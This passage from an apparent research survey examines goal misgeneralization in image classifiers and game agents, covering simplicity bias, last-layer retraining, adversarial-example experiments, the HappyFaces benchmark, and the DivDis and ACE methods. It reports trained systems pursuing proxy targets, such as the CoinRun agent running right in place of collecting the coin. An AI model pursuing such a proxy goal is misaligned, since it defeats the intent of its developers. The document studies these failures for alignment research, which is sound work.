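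Whether the bird classifier passes therefore depends on what "from scratch" means. Its advantage is 57 points over a network with random weights, but under 4 points over tuning the pretrained network it started from. *Goal Misgeneralization* calls its definition of capability provisional and doesn't specify which comparison to use.

The definition also doesn't require that the skill come from training on the task. Read literally, it counts a network that learned about birds from ImageNet as capable of sorting them, so the bird classifier meets the capability requirement. This seems reasonable, since an engineer who wants to fix the classifier will care whether the features exist, not where they came from. But any classifier built on a large pretrained network would then meet the requirement very easily, so whether it shows goal misgeneralization would depend almost entirely on whether it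 competently follows the proxy. CoinRun provides stronger evidence because the agent learned to dodge obstacles in the same training that gave it the wrong target.

The complaint about the refitting images is weaker. Those images supply the missing target, but any tuning has to do that, and the 35.6% result shows that they don't supply the skill. The Waterbirds images might still have been unusually helpful, because *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that, of four standard benchmarks, only Waterbirds has held-out data distributed differently from its training data. However, Kirichenko and colleagues still got 90.2% when they refitted the last layer on a balanced selection of the original training images.

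### Features that networks never learned

The test is useful only if some classifiers fail it, and some do. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. They trained four kinds of network and then shuffled one half of the test images at a time. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Yet a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicle task was learnable.

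Simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. It can persist even when that feature is less reliable than more complex ones. In one artificial dataset, a simple feature could predict the label at most 95% of the time, while each of several complex features could predict it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, although the same networks scored 100% when that feature was removed.

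Shuffling shows what a network's answers depend on, but not what its features contain. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two-part images with smaller networks trained from random weights, then refitted the last layer. The bottom half, which always determined the label, showed harder digits (7 or 9), clothes (a coat or a dress) or vehicles. When the top half also matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group, as simplicity bias would predict. After refitting, they did well on digits and clothes.

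They also ran a control for this objection. They trained a network only on the top digits, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves. It scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. Its original training included no clothes, so a high score after refitting doesn't show that the original training taught the skill. When the top half had always matched the bottom, the networks trained on full images scored higher than this control only on digits, by 99% to 92%. On vehicles they did about as badly as the control, so they had probably learned little about vehicles, which would make their failure one of capability.

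But when the top half matched the label in 99% of training images instead of all of them, the refitted networks beat the control on all three kinds of image. A few exceptions were apparently enough for the networks to learn the harder feature, though they still relied on the easy one.

That isn't a general rule. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list held an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half held a harder feature that takes several layers to compute. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks already preferred the easy one when it matched 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen then trained new linear layers to read each feature from the frozen networks, which is essentially what refitting does. They could reliably recover the harder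 feature only from networks that were using it, and more powerful nonlinear decoders did little better. Networks here hardly ever learned a feature without using it, even though the two features often disagreed in training.

Training can even make a useful feature harder to recover. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained networks' features, but in some layers shape was less readable than in an untrained network. Even untrained networks' features contain a lot of information. In another set of pictures, made of large letters built from small ones, Hermann and Lampinen could identify either the large or the small letter from an untrained network's features more than 60% of the time, when chance was 4.3%. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for the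 quick-tuning test, because a classifier that does no better than one hasn't learned much.

Theoretical work mostly concerns much simpler networks, and it supports the pessimistic results. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues prove that, after training on one artificial dataset, a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the simple feature, and its weights on the complex one have barely changed. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined simplicity bias more generally and showed that such networks have it. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reaches a similar result for a two-layer image network, which quickly learns the proxy and barely learns the intended feature.

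*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network learns the proxy faster early in training:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the proxy and the intended feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the proxy matches the label. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the proxy needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature. But a network that learns the proxy first can still learn the intended feature later, and a pretrained network may already have it. So the theory doesn't contradict the bird results, though it's a good reason not to assume that other classifiers have learned features they don't use.

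### When refitting isn't enough

A classifier can also fail the test even when it has useful information about the intended target, because refitting the last layer only changes the weight on each feature. If one feature responds to both the bird and the water, reweighting that feature can't separate the two.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that this limits the method in practice, and traces the problem largely to global average pooling. Just before the last layer, many image networks have a grid of values for each feature, with one value for each region of the picture. Pooling replaces the grid with its average, which mixes regions showing the bird with regions showing the background. The paper proposes using a learned weighting of the regions instead, and retraining it together with the last layer. This is still a small change to the network, but it can select the bird's regions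 before they are mixed with the rest. So a poor score after refitting only the last layer is weak evidence that a classifier lacks the skill.

Refitting the last layer sometimes doesn't help because it is already about as good as it can be. Izmailov and colleagues found this for many classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the proxy is the tube used to treat them. They suggest that these classifiers were already weighting their features correctly. If so, any remaining errors on untreated patients come from the features themselves and look more like a capability failure than a wrong target.

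The texture-biased ImageNet networks are an intermediate case. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the kind of stylized pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to retrain a whole network. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81.4% that full retraining achieved, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Either the network had learned too little about shape, or its features mixed shape and texture so thoroughly that a new last layer couldn't separate them.

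## Adversarial images: broken skill or competent use of the wrong feature

Langosco and colleagues illustrate why the two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning by asking whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described the best-known case in 2014, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added. The photograph looks unchanged to people, and the pattern looks like coloured static even when magnified, but the network classifies the altered image as a gibbon with high confidence.

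Some of the invisible patterns in adversarial images are also useful for classifying ordinary photographs. A network that relies on them may be using a proxy, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. Its error looks like a malfunction because the picture contains no snow or ruler that could explain the answer.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

An attacker with access to the network can calculate how to change each pixel to make "gibbon" more likely. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats this several times, keeping the total change below a small limit. This almost always succeeds, but success alone is weak evidence that the network is following a proxy, because the attacker was searching for anything that would produce "gibbon" and may have found a meaningless quirk of one network.

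Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns mean anything outside the network that the attacker used:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat". Alter the photograph slightly until the network answers "cat".
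3. Label the altered photograph "cat". To a person, it is simply a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these altered photographs alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, every class was equally likely to be the target. In the fixed version, each class had its own target, so every dog might be labeled "cat". They also ran both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet.

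| Training set | CIFAR-10, test accuracy (%) | Reduced ImageNet, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed version is the more striking result because the visible animal was misleading. Dog shapes were always labelled "cat", so a network that had learned from shapes would label ordinary dogs as cats and score about 0%. The new network had never trained on a correctly labelled picture, yet it got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right. It must have learned something from the alterations that is also present in ordinary photographs.

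Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x and adjusted to average zero. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other, and δ is any change to the picture within the attacker's limit.

- A feature is useful if E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over ordinary pictures.
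- It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, so that it still points to the right class after the worst alteration.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and not the second.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and y times a feature's value f(x) averages 1 for a feature that measures black-and-white fur and 0.05 for one that measures a faint pattern. If an attacker can lower either average by 0.1, the fur feature still averages 0.9, but the faint one falls to −0.05 and points to the wrong class. On ordinary pictures, the faint feature helps a little, and hundreds like it could help a lot. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps, whether or not people can see it.

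This could also explain why an alteration made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar faint features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Two objections to the experiment

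The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations can also contain traces of the visible features. Altering a dog image towards "cat" may make the dog slightly more cat-like, in ways a person would recognize if they were stronger. A network could learn from these traces in the random version, where the visible animal otherwise gives no information about the label. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say this is one of the main reasons they made the fixed version. There, the slight cat-likeness can't outweigh the visible features of the dog, which is itself labelled "cat".

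Eric Wallace argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network may just be copying the old one. Wallace found that a network can learn a task from another network's mistaken labels even on unaltered pictures. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the copying works between different network designs, so the new network can't be reproducing the old one's weights. It must be learning the same features, as they had claimed, and those features must be useful on ordinary photographs for the network to do well there.

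Their reply seems right, but the comparison also shows that the phenomenon can occur with visible patterns. In their example, a moderately accurate network associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association from the first network's errors, and would classify many real frogs correctly. The green background is a proxy for the frog, as grass is for the cow in the earlier example.

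### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The most important comment came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that behave very differently. Nakkiran suspected that the usual method picks up real features by accident. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, for example, so pushing a dog towards "plane" may make the picture bluer. To avoid this, he trained ten further networks on the same task and looked for alterations that minimize

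L(f, x, t) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y).

Here L is the error, f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class and the fᵢ are the other ten networks. The first term rewards an alteration for fooling f, and the second penalizes it for fooling the others. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a freshly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment, using the next class on the list as each class's target.

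| Alterations | Fool the original network (%) | Fool a fresh network (%) | Retrained network gives true class (%) | Retrained network gives next class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, limit per pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Usual method, limit on total change | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total change | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

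The last two columns are for ordinary photographs. A network that learned from the alterations would give the true class, while one that learned from the visible animals would give the next class. With Nakkiran's alterations, the retrained network almost never gave the true class. It had learned from the animals and their wrong labels, because the alterations contained nothing it could use.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be easy to attack even when its data contain no faint features. He generated all-black and all-white pictures, added a little noise to the pixels, and mislabeled 10% of the pictures. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can classify these pictures correctly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. He trained a standard network on 10,000 of them until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 then changed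 its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network resisted attack, so the weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They argue that fixing the bugs won't remove the problem, because some adversarial examples exploit features that really do predict the label, but they say they never meant to claim that all of them do. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit their account well, since when an alteration doesn't fool other networks, they also learn nothing from it.

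A less secure part of their reply is the report that networks trained on their fixed-target set learn the faint features better than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication, the network learned the faint features slightly better when the limit applied to the total change (33.2% against 27.3%), but learned the visible ones better when it applied to each pixel (40.4% against 23.7%). Both networks learned something real from the alterations, but which features a network learns better seems to depend on how the attacker made those alterations.

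Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for any robust feature you can construct a fragile one that matches it on every ordinary picture. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits odd combinations, such as a useful robust feature added to useless noise. But attacking that combination would flip only the noise, so a network trained on the altered pictures would attach the useful part to the wrong label and fail the test. The retraining result is therefore better evidence than the definition.

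### Telling proxy use from malfunction

A good practical test is whether an alteration also fools a fresh network, one that wasn't used to make the alteration. Expecting it to do so is a real prediction, like predicting that a classifier will answer "wolf" for a husky on snow. With the usual method and a limit on the total change, that prediction was right 82.5% of the time. Adversarial errors look like use of a proxy when they transfer in this way and can be used to train a new network to classify ordinary pictures. Errors that fool one network and are useless for training others look like malfunction, as does the failure on black and white squares.

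The classifier's error on the altered panda picture could come from a broken skill or from competent use of the wrong feature. People often cite it as an example of a broken classifier, but the picture and the wrong answer aren't enough to tell which kind of error it is. To find out, one would have to test other networks on the same picture and, ideally, retrain on many pictures made in the same way.

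Even the adversarial errors that transfer between networks differ from mistaking a husky on snow for a wolf. Snow is separate from the wolf, whereas *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that faint features are typically entangled with larger patterns that people can interpret. If a faint feature of pandas is a detail of panda fur, a network that responds to it is using part of the intended target rather than something that happened to appear beside it. In support, the paper reports that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made using networks trained to resist attack, which rely on the larger patterns, than when they are made using ordinary networks.

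People may not be entirely blind to these patterns either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and scored well above chance on most of them. This result may not extend to alterations as faint as the panda's. The paper accepts that the features are useful for predicting the labels of natural pictures, so calling them "wrong" is a judgement about what the designers wanted. The training labels don't include that judgement, since "panda" is the correct label whichever feature a network uses.

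### Crowded features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation that fits neither category neatly. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a "gibbon" feature by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the gibbon feature by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the picture contains nothing gibbon-like.

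They first tested this in tiny networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attack reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could separate ResNet18's activity into distinct features. This worked better for versions trained to resist attack, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last group of layers, strong attacks activated about 351 features, compared with about 126 for clean images.

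On this account, the network has a real skill but stores it in a way that an attacker can exploit. That seems more like a malfunction than pursuit of a proxy, because the gibbon feature responds to interference rather than to anything in the picture associated with gibbons. But Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures, since the alterations would contain combinations of features that are useful elsewhere. They didn't rerun that experiment. Their explanation would presumably require the new network to have much the same overlaps as the old one, which is possible but needs evidence.

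They also couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability to adversarial images superposition causes. Their results are good evidence that superposition contributes, but weaker evidence that it replaces the explanation Ilyas and colleagues gave.

### The panda in the forum

Commenters also argued about the panda under *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik's post on separating capabilities from alignment. Someone asked for a capability failure that wasn't also an objective failure. A commenter offered the panda, arguing that the system is only a classifier with no mesa-optimiser, so only its capabilities can have failed.

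That argument would also make the CoinRun agent, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, a capability failure, because it has no known inner optimiser either. The agent was a feedforward network, and Langosco and colleagues counted it as misgeneralizing because of how it behaved, without finding a search process inside it. The argument also doesn't account for the possibility that the network misclassifies the panda because of a feature it uses well.

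The questioner wasn't satisfied, and asked why this wouldn't be an objective failure if the objective is "classify pandas accurately". That is the designers' objective, and the network falls short of it whether it is broken or following a proxy. Calling this a wrong objective would require evidence that the network does something else well, which the transfer and retraining experiments try to provide.

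Another commenter replied that, if the panda isn't a capability problem, it is "Goodharting", meaning that the network did well on a measure that wasn't quite what people wanted. Training minimizes error on ordinary pictures, and faint features help with that. The commenter added that training doesn't reward resisting attacks, so features that don't help might remain too. This fits both sides of the *Distill* discussion, since the helpful features correspond to those Ilyas and colleagues describe and the unhelpful ones to Nakkiran's bugs.

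The Goodhart description is only partly right, though. In the coloured-digit test, the training labels usually sided with colour when colour and digit disagreed. Here the labels never side against the panda. If someone added the altered panda to the training set with its correct label, the same measure of error would count "gibbon" as wrong. Adversarial training does this systematically by minimizing

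E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)],

the error after the worst allowed alteration. So the measure gives the right verdict on distinguishing inputs, and the training set simply lacks them, as in CoinRun. But running right never earned the CoinRun agent more than collecting the coin would have, while faint features can raise a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. To that extent, the training measure really does favour them.

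### Robots that plan badly

The same commenter thought that robots offer cleaner examples of capability failure. Many robots plan by searching for movements that score well on a hand-written reward function. In a new setting, the search may be too hard, and the robot performs poorly by its own reward function. Much of this planning is local, meaning it improves a path through small changes. If every small change makes a bad path worse, the robot can get stuck with it even when a much better path exists.

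This is a clearer case because the goal is written down separately from the search. An engineer can read the reward function, confirm that it hasn't changed, and attribute the failure to the search. A classifier has no such part to read, because the error measure used to train it is not stored in the finished network.

The questioner asked why even this wouldn't be an objective failure, if the objective is to maximize reward. The commenter conceded that one can always redescribe the failure that way by inferring a reward function from what the robot did. If the inference assumes that the robot plans perfectly, it returns a different reward function from the one the engineer put in. The commenter attributed this point to Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a system's goals from its planning errors.

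Several such descriptions fit the panda. The network could be pursuing "name the animal" with a planner that fails on certain patterns, or flawlessly pursuing "name the class that the faint features indicate". Both give the answer "gibbon". We can read the robot's reward function, so we know which description of the robot is right and can show that assuming perfect planning leads to the wrong one. This is a good reason to reject that assumption, but it doesn't help us choose a description for the panda.

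The questioner then asked why anyone should prefer two axes of robustness to one if behaviour doesn't divide into planning and goals. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann show only that the division needs further assumptions, and that people usually have more information than behaviour alone. People can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence, and they can experiment on a model by fine-tuning or prompting it.

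That is a good answer in general, but it may not support the proxy explanation here. A plain classifier takes no prompts, so only tuning is left, and the quick-tuning test requires the network to be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. The network recognizes ordinary pictures of pandas, but the new task is to recognize pictures altered to cause errors. Gorton and Lewis say that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. If slight tuning can't make the network resist attack, the panda example fails the test, and even errors that transfer between networks wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization under Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition. Whether it can is uncertain, because the computation needed for full adversarial training doesn't show how much resistance a little tuning would produce.

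The commenter cared about the difference because capability failures might disappear as models grow, while alignment failures might get worse. Engstrom and colleagues describe a similar hope that, if adversarial examples were all bugs, researchers could remove them by building better models. Stopping training early did fix the network that classified black and white squares. But when errors come from faint features that help on ordinary pictures, a network that learns those features better may be easier to fool, as Ilyas and colleagues found when they compared the five designs.

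## A face benchmark built to measure goal misgeneralization

The wolf photographs, coloured digits and altered pandas mostly come from research on problems other than goal misgeneralization. In 2022, the company Aligned AI released an image benchmark specifically for goal misgeneralization. Its announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, presents the benchmark as a measure of how well image classifiers avoid this failure.

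The company works on what it calls concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept or goal learned in a narrow setting to a wider one. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer from the same group, discuss both a classifier that separates wolves from foxes by background colour and the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. They assume that these are the same kind of problem, which a sceptic about classifiers disputes.

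### Smiling faces marked "SAD"

Each picture in the benchmark, called HappyFaces, shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. There are three sets of pictures:

- In the labelled set, smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always say "SAD".
- The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word.
- The validation set has equal numbers of each combination. The company also kept back a similar test set.

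A picture whose word and expression conflict, such as a smiling face marked "SAD", is a distinguishing input. The share of these pictures in the unlabelled set is its mix rate. A method must use the first two sets to produce two classifiers, one that sorts by the word and one that sorts by the expression. The method gets no information about which unlabelled pictures conflict.

The company scores a method by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of pictures correctly. It also reports the method's average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, where 1 is perfect. The best results in the announcement were a performance of 0.925 at a 10% mix rate and an average of 0.903. Both apparently came from the company's own method, which it hadn't yet published.

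### What the score measures

The announcement warns that mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, so only results above that matter. A classifier that isn't random at all can also get stuck there. Suppose a developer trains one ordinary classifier and submits it as both the word classifier and the expression classifier. It labels every matching picture correctly, and it follows the word in a share c of the conflicting ones. Half of the validation pictures conflict, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5c at reading words and 0.5 + 0.5(1 − c) at reading expressions. The average is

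½ × [(0.5 + 0.5c) + (0.5 + 0.5(1 − c))] = 0.75.

The c cancels out. A classifier that identifies every expression correctly and ignores the words gets 0.75, and so does one that uses only the words. If the developer wanted to detect emotions, only the first has the right target, but their scores are the same. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method can find both readings of the labels, not whether a trained classifier uses the wrong one.

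The ambiguity was deliberate. According to the announcement, answering "happy" for an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" is a mistake if the developer wanted an emotion detector, but correct if the developer wanted a text reader. The labelled pictures are consistent with both goals. The company's ideal system would detect the ambiguity, work out both possibilities and ask a person. But Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires behaviour to depart from an intended goal, and here there is no intended goal until the person answers.

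Researchers could still use the pictures to test for goal misgeneralization. They could name expression as the intended target, train an ordinary classifier on the labelled set, and count how often it classifies by the word when the word and expression conflict. They would also need the quick-tuning test to check whether the classifier can read expressions. The announcement suggests that a typical network might classify by the word because it's more prominent, but gives no measured rate.

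### Diversify and Disambiguate

The announcement compares the company's method with DivDis, an academic method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed in *Diversify and Disambiguate* for labels that fit more than one rule. Their running example is classifying pictures of cows and camels. The correct label for one picture of a cow in the desert would show whether the developer wanted to sort by animal or by background.

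In the first stage, "diversify", they train a network with several final layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Each head gives its own label. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero when one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. R discourages a head from predicting the same label for every picture, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over simple disagreement because a head that always predicted the opposite of another would disagree with it on every picture while using the same feature.

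In the second stage, "disambiguate", a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head that gets the most of them right is selected. The default was sixteen labels, but one was enough in a test that paired handwritten digits with vehicles. Sometimes a person can choose a head without new labels by looking at which part of a training picture each head responds to.

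For their main tests, Lee and colleagues removed from standard datasets every training example where the proxy and the target conflicted. On Waterbirds, two ordinary networks trained separately got 34.8% of the worst group right, and letting a person choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to follow the background. DivDis got 82.4%, and with four labels from the new conditions it also did better than an ordinary network whose last layer was refitted with 128 labels.

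DivDis also did well on a large set of tumour images, where the test images came from a hospital that wasn't in the labelled data. It was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled images. It did less well on the standard hair-colour task, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. Another method got 81.1% when researchers could use group labels to tune its settings, but only 40.6% when they couldn't.

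The bird result adds to the refitting experiments by showing that a network can learn the intended feature without labelled exceptions, as long as there are unlabelled pictures in which the cues point to different labels. But the diversifying stage changes the shared layers as well as the heads, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary network already had the feature.

### Looking for rarer conflicts

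DivDis works best when the two cues are independent in the unlabelled pictures, which for HappyFaces means a mix rate of about 50%. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, half smiling and half marked "HAPPY", and the mix rate is 10%. A perfect word reader and a perfect expression reader would disagree on 100 of them. Two heads with evenly split answers have zero mutual information only if they disagree on 500. Such heads would make at least 400 mistakes between them, so at least one would be wrong on 200 or more pictures. The correct pair of readings has a mutual information of about 0.37 nats, so the DivDis objective penalizes it.

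Aligned AI's method, later called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), avoids this by asking for less disagreement. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published the details. With two heads and two labels, it works roughly like this:

1. Train both heads to give the right labels on the labelled pictures.
2. Choose a lower bound for the mix rate, say 10%. For 1,000 unlabelled pictures, that means at least 100 conflicts, or 50 of each kind if the two kinds are equally common.
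3. Find the 50 pictures for which "head 1 answers sad and head 2 answers happy" is most probable, according to the heads themselves. Train the heads to give those answers more confidently.
4. Do the same for the 50 pictures most likely to get the opposite pair of answers.
5. Repeat as training continues, raising the number of pictures gradually from zero.

Small accidental differences between the heads grow into two distinct readings, and the heads can still agree on everything else. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of readings has the lowest possible penalty whenever the chosen bound is no higher than the real rate of conflict. DivDis has that property only at one mix rate. But their proof doesn't show that training will find the correct pair, since other pairs may have an equally low penalty.

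A person then looks at a picture on which the heads disagree and says which answer is right. With two candidates, this gives one bit of information. According to the announcement, this is a better use of a person's time than ordinary labelling because the answer applies to every future conflict, not just one picture. This holds only if one of the two candidates is what the developer meant.

In tests on six datasets, ACE did better than DivDis and another rival at a mix rate of 10% when its bound was 10%, and at mix rates of 50% and above when its bound was 50%. With the 50% bound, it did poorly when conflicts were rarer than that, so users need a reasonable guess about how often the cues conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate this rate, but they chose the method's threshold using information about the true mix rate. They also acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree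 about some unrelated feature. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, a separate study of methods like DivDis, found them highly sensitive to the make-up of the unlabelled data.

Aligned AI has a commercial interest in these results. It designed HappyFaces, set the first records on it with an unpublished method, and chose to average over mix rates of 0% to 30%, which leaves out the rate at which DivDis works best. That range is reasonable, because conflicts may well be rare when a system first encounters them. But outsiders couldn't check the records. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, showed the company's technology finding a second reading for a tank detector that had learned to respond to brightness. A reader who asked how the technology worked was told that a paper was forthcoming. The 2025 paper mostly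 fixes this problem, because other researchers can now implement the method. It also discloses a pending patent and partial funding from the company.

### Is this just clustering?

One commenter under the announcement thought the benchmark no longer seemed to be about out-of-distribution problems, meaning failures on inputs unlike those in training. It looked more like clustering, which is the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. The commenter sketched a simple solution:

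1. Sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters.
2. Use the labelled pictures to identify two of them: A (mostly labelled "happy") and B (mostly labelled "sad"). Call the others C and D.
3. Build one classifier that answers "happy" for A and C, and another that answers "happy" for A and D.

If the clusters are the four combinations of facial expression and word, one of these classifiers classifies by word and the other by expression. The commenter didn't expect this approach to win, because its first step ignores useful information in the labels, but thought a specialized clustering method could do better.

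The objection is partly right. A method trains on unlabelled pictures of all four kinds, so it has already seen smiling faces marked "SAD" before the test begins. Daniels and colleagues themselves class ACE and DivDis as domain adaptation, in which a system gets unlabelled examples from the new conditions in advance. ACE also has something in common with clustering. It tends to push the boundary between "happy" and "sad" into regions with few pictures, which helps only if the pictures form groups that match human concepts.

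The meaning of the labels remains out of distribution. Sorting the pictures can't show whether "happy" should apply to an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY", because the labelled set has no such face. An ordinary classifier still has to extend its rule to those pictures, and could do so wrongly. So the pictures do pose the problem of goal misgeneralization, although the benchmark's score mostly measures how well a method can find the alternatives.

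The commenter also suggested that, if general clustering fails here, a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Faces differ in hair, age and lighting as well as expression, so four clusters could easily form around the wrong features. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI, who co-wrote the paper behind the one-step argument about classifiers, made a related point in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He said that settling on two readings is a human judgement about which features matter. In a picture of one zero above another, people see two features, but every curve of each digit could also serve as a feature. He answered that the unlabelled data show which features vary separately, and therefore which readings are worth considering.

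That helps, but someone still has to choose the number of heads. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures made of four parts, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Two heads were too few. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% on the easiest part, handwritten digits, but only 53.4% on the hardest, where guessing would give 50%. If the developer had meant the classifier to use the hardest part, none of the four heads would have been a good choice.

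The announcement's authors replied only to a later comment. Someone had asked how to stop contestants from cropping the pictures to separate the word from the face, and was told that this would be cheating because it uses a person's knowledge of the features. The first commenter remarked that a company buying a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. The authors agreed and said they meant the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool, which engineers would run on top of a deployed system to detect when features that used to occur together no longer do. The commenter accepted this explanation. It also fits the way the score is calculated, which rates the tool and not the system it monitors.

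### From labels to a game agent

Armstrong told AXRP that the group began with image classification to get practical experience, not because it was especially relevant. In 2023 they applied ACE to the version of CoinRun in which the coin moves. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023) presents the result as solving goal misgeneralization in that game.

They first trained an ordinary agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. ACE then collected images from 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. It compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels,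 using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also made a "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two functions without a person choosing between them.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42 |
| ACE, after one bit of feedback | 71.70 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, because the last agent beat the random one by 16.20 points and the ordinary agent beat it by 3.63. The last agent got the coin in about 13 more levels out of every 100 than the ordinary agent did, but it still missed the coin in 28, so "solving" seems too strong. The researchers don't report how often an agent trained with the true reward in these levels would succeed, which makes it hard to tell how many of the misses come from the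 difficulty of the game.

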